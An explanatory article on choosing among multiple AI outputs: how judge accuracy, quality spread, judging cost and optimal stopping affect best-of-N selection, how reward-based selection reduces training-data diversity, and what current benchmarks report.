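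Dhingra notes that businesses usually want reproducible responses and treat a chatbot's inconsistent answers to the same question as a compliance failure. If an airline's chatbot correctly says whether a guitar counts as hand luggage 90 per cent of the time, two passengers who ask will get opposite answers 18 per cent of the time, so the airline needs very little variation as well as a high average.

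The average is also the better target when judging is slow or unreliable. A laboratory that needs months to test one chemistry proposal can't test fifty and pick the best. A language-model judge can also leave a user unable to pick the best answer, as Landesberg (2026) showed in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many teams would accept. But most of that agreement was about which prompts got good answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and GPT-5 gave equal scores to two thirds of the pairs.

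Keeping the answer GPT-5 scored highest captured 21 per cent of a perfect judge's gain over a random pick. This share equals the selector accuracy in the bell-curve formula, so with four draws an extra point of spread helps only as much as raising the mean by about 0.2 points. Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly, instead of scoring each alone, raised the share to 61 per cent. That test used pairs, some of them very easy, and the improvement did not always carry over to choosing among four.

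Dhingra's survey sorts tasks by what they are for:

| Objective | Variation between outputs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Harmful | Naming the capital of France |
| Usefulness to the person asking | Mostly welcome | Brainstorming |
| Fair representation | Welcome | Which kinds of people appear in stories |
| Safety | Harmful | Refusing to help with a weapon, however someone words the request |

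One request can fall under several of these. Someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain needs the same facts and safe dosages every time, but also a range of treatments to consider.

Fair representation is an exception to the rule that variety matters only when somebody selects among the outputs. A publisher that generates thousands of schoolbook exercises may use every one and still want the people in them to differ. If all the doctors are men, no single exercise is wrong, so an average of exercise scores won't reveal the problem.

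### The cost of judging one more output

Another draw is worth judging only while the expected improvement exceeds the cost:

selector accuracy × spread × (m(N+1) − m(N)) > cost of judging one output

Spread here means the spread within a pool, and the cost must be in the same units as quality. The gain from each extra draw shrinks quickly. With a perfect judge and a spread of 1, the values in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* imply that the eleventh draw adds about 0.05 to expected quality and the twenty-first about 0.02.

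Suppose one standard deviation of quality in a product name is worth $1,000 to a company, and assessing each name costs $20 in employee time. The cost per name is then 0.02 standard deviations, and a perfect judge should stop at 22 names. The table gives the best pool size for other costs.

| Cost of judging one output, in standard deviations of quality | Perfect judge | Judge with accuracy 0.3 |
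|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 22 | 8 |
| 0.005 | 74 | 26 |
| 0.001 | about 320 | 106 |

A poor judge gains less from each output and so should look at fewer of them.

The loss also depends on how carefully the judge evaluates each option. In their basic model of Netflix's tests, Sudijono and colleagues assume that each user can take part in only one test at a time. With 250 million users and no other costs, they calculate that Netflix should put far fewer users on each test so that it can run more tests, although each result would be less certain.

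Someone who reads outputs one at a time can do better by stopping at a good enough output than by fixing the number to read in advance. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) uses Weitzman's reservation price as a quality threshold for language-model outputs, and the reader stops at the first output that beats it. If quality follows a bell curve and reading each output counts as a loss of 0.05 standard deviations of quality, the threshold is 1.26 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect judge then reads 9.6 outputs on average and chooses one that averages 1.73 standard deviations above the mean. Always reading ten and choosing the best gives an average of 1.54.

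That calculation assumes the reader knows the distribution of quality. Kalayci and colleagues instead estimate the threshold from the scores seen so far. On two collections of user requests, their method matched best-of-N with 15 to 35 per cent fewer generations.

Waiting time matters too. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) describes a method that draws one batch, times it, and draws a second only if the best answer so far is poor enough to justify the likely delay. A slow first batch usually means the server is busy, so the method then accepts a weaker answer. In simulations, it reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-N with a lower combined total of generations and time.

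### Ten outputs or ten thousand

The lookup table of m(N) stops at 200, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that works up to a hundred million draws:

m(N) ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴

At N = 10,000 it gives 3.86, compared with 1.54 for ten draws. Multiplying these figures by the selector's accuracy gives the most average quality a user should give up for one extra point of spread. That is 1.54 points with a perfect judge who reads ten outputs, and 3.86 with a perfect program that checks ten thousand.

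People reading ten outputs usually judge them far from perfectly. At an accuracy of 0.3, near the top of the range for models choosing between research hypotheses, the expected gain from picking one of the ten falls to 0.46 standard deviations. Such a reader should mostly choose the source with the better average and use spread to decide between sources with similar averages. Better judgement would help them more than reading more outputs, since an eleventh adds only about 0.014 standard deviations at that accuracy.

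Rare successes matter much more to someone with an automatic checker. Half the time, the best of 10,000 outputs comes from the top 0.007 per cent of what the model produces, and the model's average quality is very little help in predicting how good those outputs are. A bell curve fitted to ordinary outputs may also be badly wrong that far out, so the only safe way to compare two models is to draw a large number of samples from each.

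The checker also has to be extremely accurate. Suppose one output in 10,000 is a real solution and one wrong output in 1,000 passes the checks. A pool of 10,000 will then contain about ten false successes for each real one. A person with time to read about ten outputs could still find the real solution, so a checker can narrow the pool and a person can make the final choice. The ten-thousandth draw raises the expected best score by only about 0.000025 standard deviations, so it is worthwhile only if generating and checking it costs almost nothing.

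### How a mean misranks models for someone who chooses

In an invented example, model C has a mean quality of 7.0 and a spread of 0.6, and model D has a mean quality of 6.5 and a spread of 1.0. The table gives the expected quality of the selected output with a perfect judge and with a judge whose accuracy is 0.5.

| Draws | C, perfect judge | D, perfect judge | C, accuracy 0.5 | D, accuracy 0.5 |
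|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 6.50 | 7.00 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 7.62 | 7.53 | 7.31 | 7.01 |
| 16 | 8.06 | 8.27 | 7.53 | 7.38 |
| 64 | 8.41 | 8.84 | 7.70 | 7.67 |
| 200 | 8.65 | 9.25 | 7.82 | 7.87 |

A benchmark that reports only the first row puts C ahead. The curves cross at six draws with a perfect judge and at about 98 with the weaker one. No single ranking is right for everyone, so a comparison should show the whole curve and state which judge was used.

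A tester can compute such a curve without drawing a new pool for every N. Suppose they have n outputs from a model, ordered from the judge's lowest score to its highest, and let qᵢ be the true quality of the i-th. Then

expected quality of the best of N = sum over i of qᵢ × C(i−1, N−1) ÷ C(n, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The i-th output wins when the other N − 1 all come from the i − 1 outputs below it. With three outputs and N = 2, the top one gets a weight of 2/3, the middle one 1/3 and the bottom one 0. The estimate is rough when N is close to n, because it then rests on the few outputs at the top.

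### What a stated judge changes

Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, drew these curves for SD3.5-M, the image model in Wang and Ying's test, and for a version of it trained further with rewards. On 398 new prompts, a single image was correct 68.0 per cent of the time for the trained version and 41.2 per cent for the original. Bhatnagar defines the exchange rate as the number of images the original needs to match one from the trained version.

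With a perfect picker, the original catches up at 7.5 images. With the picker used in practice, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads both images and text, it had not caught up after 32. Wang and Ying's crossover also came from a perfect picker in this sense.

The choice of judge mattered as much as the choice of picker. The table shows the percentage of correct images when the original had 16 attempts and the trained version had one. Every row uses the same images.

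| Who judged the images | Original, best of 16 | Trained version, one image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| Program that detects objects and checks colours | 59.5 | 70.4 |
| Model that reads images and text | 77.1 | 76.6 |

The detection program resembles the one that supplied the rewards in training, and it missed more of the original's correct images than of the trained version's. The other judge was the same kind of model as the picker, so it tended to miss the same mistakes. It passed 35 per cent of the wrong images the picker had chosen, but only 19 per cent of the trained version's wrong images. A judge that is accurate on random outputs can therefore be unreliable on selected ones. Bhatnagar recommends checking the selected images by hand.

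A single curve for the whole benchmark would also have been misleading, because the results depended on whether the prompt specified where objects should be. On the four fifths of prompts that didn't, a person usually found a correct image within three attempts from the untrained version, as often as a single image from the trained version was correct. On prompts that did, such as a laptop left of a pizza, a person found a correct image among eight from the untrained version for only 52 per cent of prompts, while a single image from the trained version was correct for 92 per cent. The untrained version's figures may be slightly too high, because one person looked through each prompt's images in turn.

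The trained version also stayed ahead when both models generated the same number of images, although its lead with a perfect picker shrank from 27 points at one image to 12 at 32. For a service with enough traffic, raising the average also takes less compute. Best-of-16 uses about 16 times as much compute per prompt as generating one image, so Bhatnagar estimates that every 1,000 hours of processor time spent on training saves an equal amount after about 134,000 prompts.

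### Distinct acceptable answers

A best-of-N curve suits someone who keeps one output, but someone who wants a shortlist needs to know how many different good answers a model can give. To measure this, a tester can draw a fixed number of outputs from each model, discard those below a stated standard, and count the distinct ideas that remain. Suppose that, out of 50 outputs each, model C gives 40 acceptable answers based on four ideas, while model D gives 25 based on twelve. C has the higher pass rate, but only D's outputs contain enough for a shortlist of ten distinct ideas.

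A benchmark that reports this count should state the standard, the number of draws and the rule for matching answers. NoveltyBench instead merges quality and distinctness into one score, so a high score could come from a few excellent answers or many passable ones.

*Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* proposes a test of how many different stories a model can write. The tester asks for a story, adds a one-line summary of it to the prompt, and asks for another story unlike those already summarised, and so on. A judge model could end the test when the quality drops too far, and the score would be the number of stories.

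### Plotting quality against diversity

Each model is a point on a plot of mean quality against set diversity. A model is a bad choice if another scores higher on both. The remaining models form a frontier along which users have to trade quality for diversity.

A plot of average quality against diversity is easy to misread. In Terwiesch and colleagues' data, GPT-4's pools held most of the best ideas, although they were less varied than the students'. On the plot, the students would sit at a diversity of 0.77 and a purchase intent of 40 per cent, GPT-4 at 0.59 and 46 per cent, and GPT-4 with examples at 0.57 and 49 per cent. All three lie on the frontier, which could be misread as showing that a company loses something by choosing GPT-4.

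For someone who keeps one output, a plot of mean quality against quality spread is more useful than the diversity plot. Models with the same expected best of N lie on a straight line, which falls by selector accuracy × m(N) for each extra unit of spread. With one draw the lines are level, so the model with the highest mean is best. The lines get steeper as the number of draws or the selector's accuracy rises. Readers can find the best model for their own number of draws and selector by sliding a ruler up the plot at the matching slope until it reaches the last model. This works only if quality roughly follows a bell curve. The diversity plot remains useful to people who want several options or care about representation.

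### When selecting only by reward discards valid answers

Building training data with best-of-N can make the data less diverse. Suppose a coding prompt has three valid kinds of solution, which make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a model's answers and always earn rewards of 8, 9 and 7 respectively. Keeping the best of two answers makes the second kind 51 per cent of the training data. Keeping the best of ten makes it 97 per cent, although the other two kinds also work.

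Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*. If one kind of answer dominates the highest rewards, then as the candidate pool grows, selection by reward ends up training the model on that kind alone, however common the others are. This is a problem only if developers want the model to keep every valid kind of answer, not just the top-scoring one. When readers' tastes differ, some may prefer the discarded kinds.

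They confirmed this in a simulation with three equally common kinds of answer and a reward that favoured one of them. Selecting answers by reward pushed the model away from the true distribution, while selecting them at random introduced no bias. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on instructions with 64 candidate answers each. Selecting by reward gave the highest reward, the lowest diversity and the worst fit to held-out answers, while random selection gave the best fit.

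Their alternative, GRADES, builds a set one answer at a time, adding whichever answer most improves a combined score for quality and coverage. The set is guaranteed to reach at least 63 per cent of the best possible combined score, and in the experiment the resulting model's outputs came closest to covering the held-out answers. The guarantee applies to the score, so it is useful only if the similarity measure distinguishes the kinds of answer people care about.

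### What current benchmarks report

Programming and mathematics benchmarks come closest to best-of-N curves when they report pass@k, the score for the best of k answers picked by a perfect checker. These figures can be unstable. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) measured how many trials model rankings took to settle on two sets of competition mathematics problems. The pass@k rankings that settled fastest took 69.5 and 48.5 trials on average, while rankings by the paper's proposed Bayesian score took 44.2 and 27.1. Testers who publish curves should therefore give confidence intervals and the number of draws.

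*RMGAP* (2026) reports best-of-N accuracy for judges. It tests whether 24 reward-model configurations rank the preferred response above all the alternatives, and also tests them on pairs of responses. It rewords each request to see whether the ranking of the responses changes. A developer could use these results to choose a judge for a best-of-N comparison, but they don't show which model writes the best pool of answers.

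Parikh's census ranks 105 models by how varied and unconventional their one-word answers are, not by quality. The ranking is fairly stable, since two random halves of the categories gave rankings that correlated at 0.87. However, of 25 models whose step-by-step reasoning users can turn off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on, so a variety score should be reported with the setting used.

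NoveltyBench is the only one of these that measures both quality and distinct answers on open-ended prompts, and it weights the answers for a user who reads several. None of them reports a best-of-N curve, scored by a named judge, for open-ended writing or ideas, so someone who wants to generate fifty names and keep one has to run that comparison on their own task.
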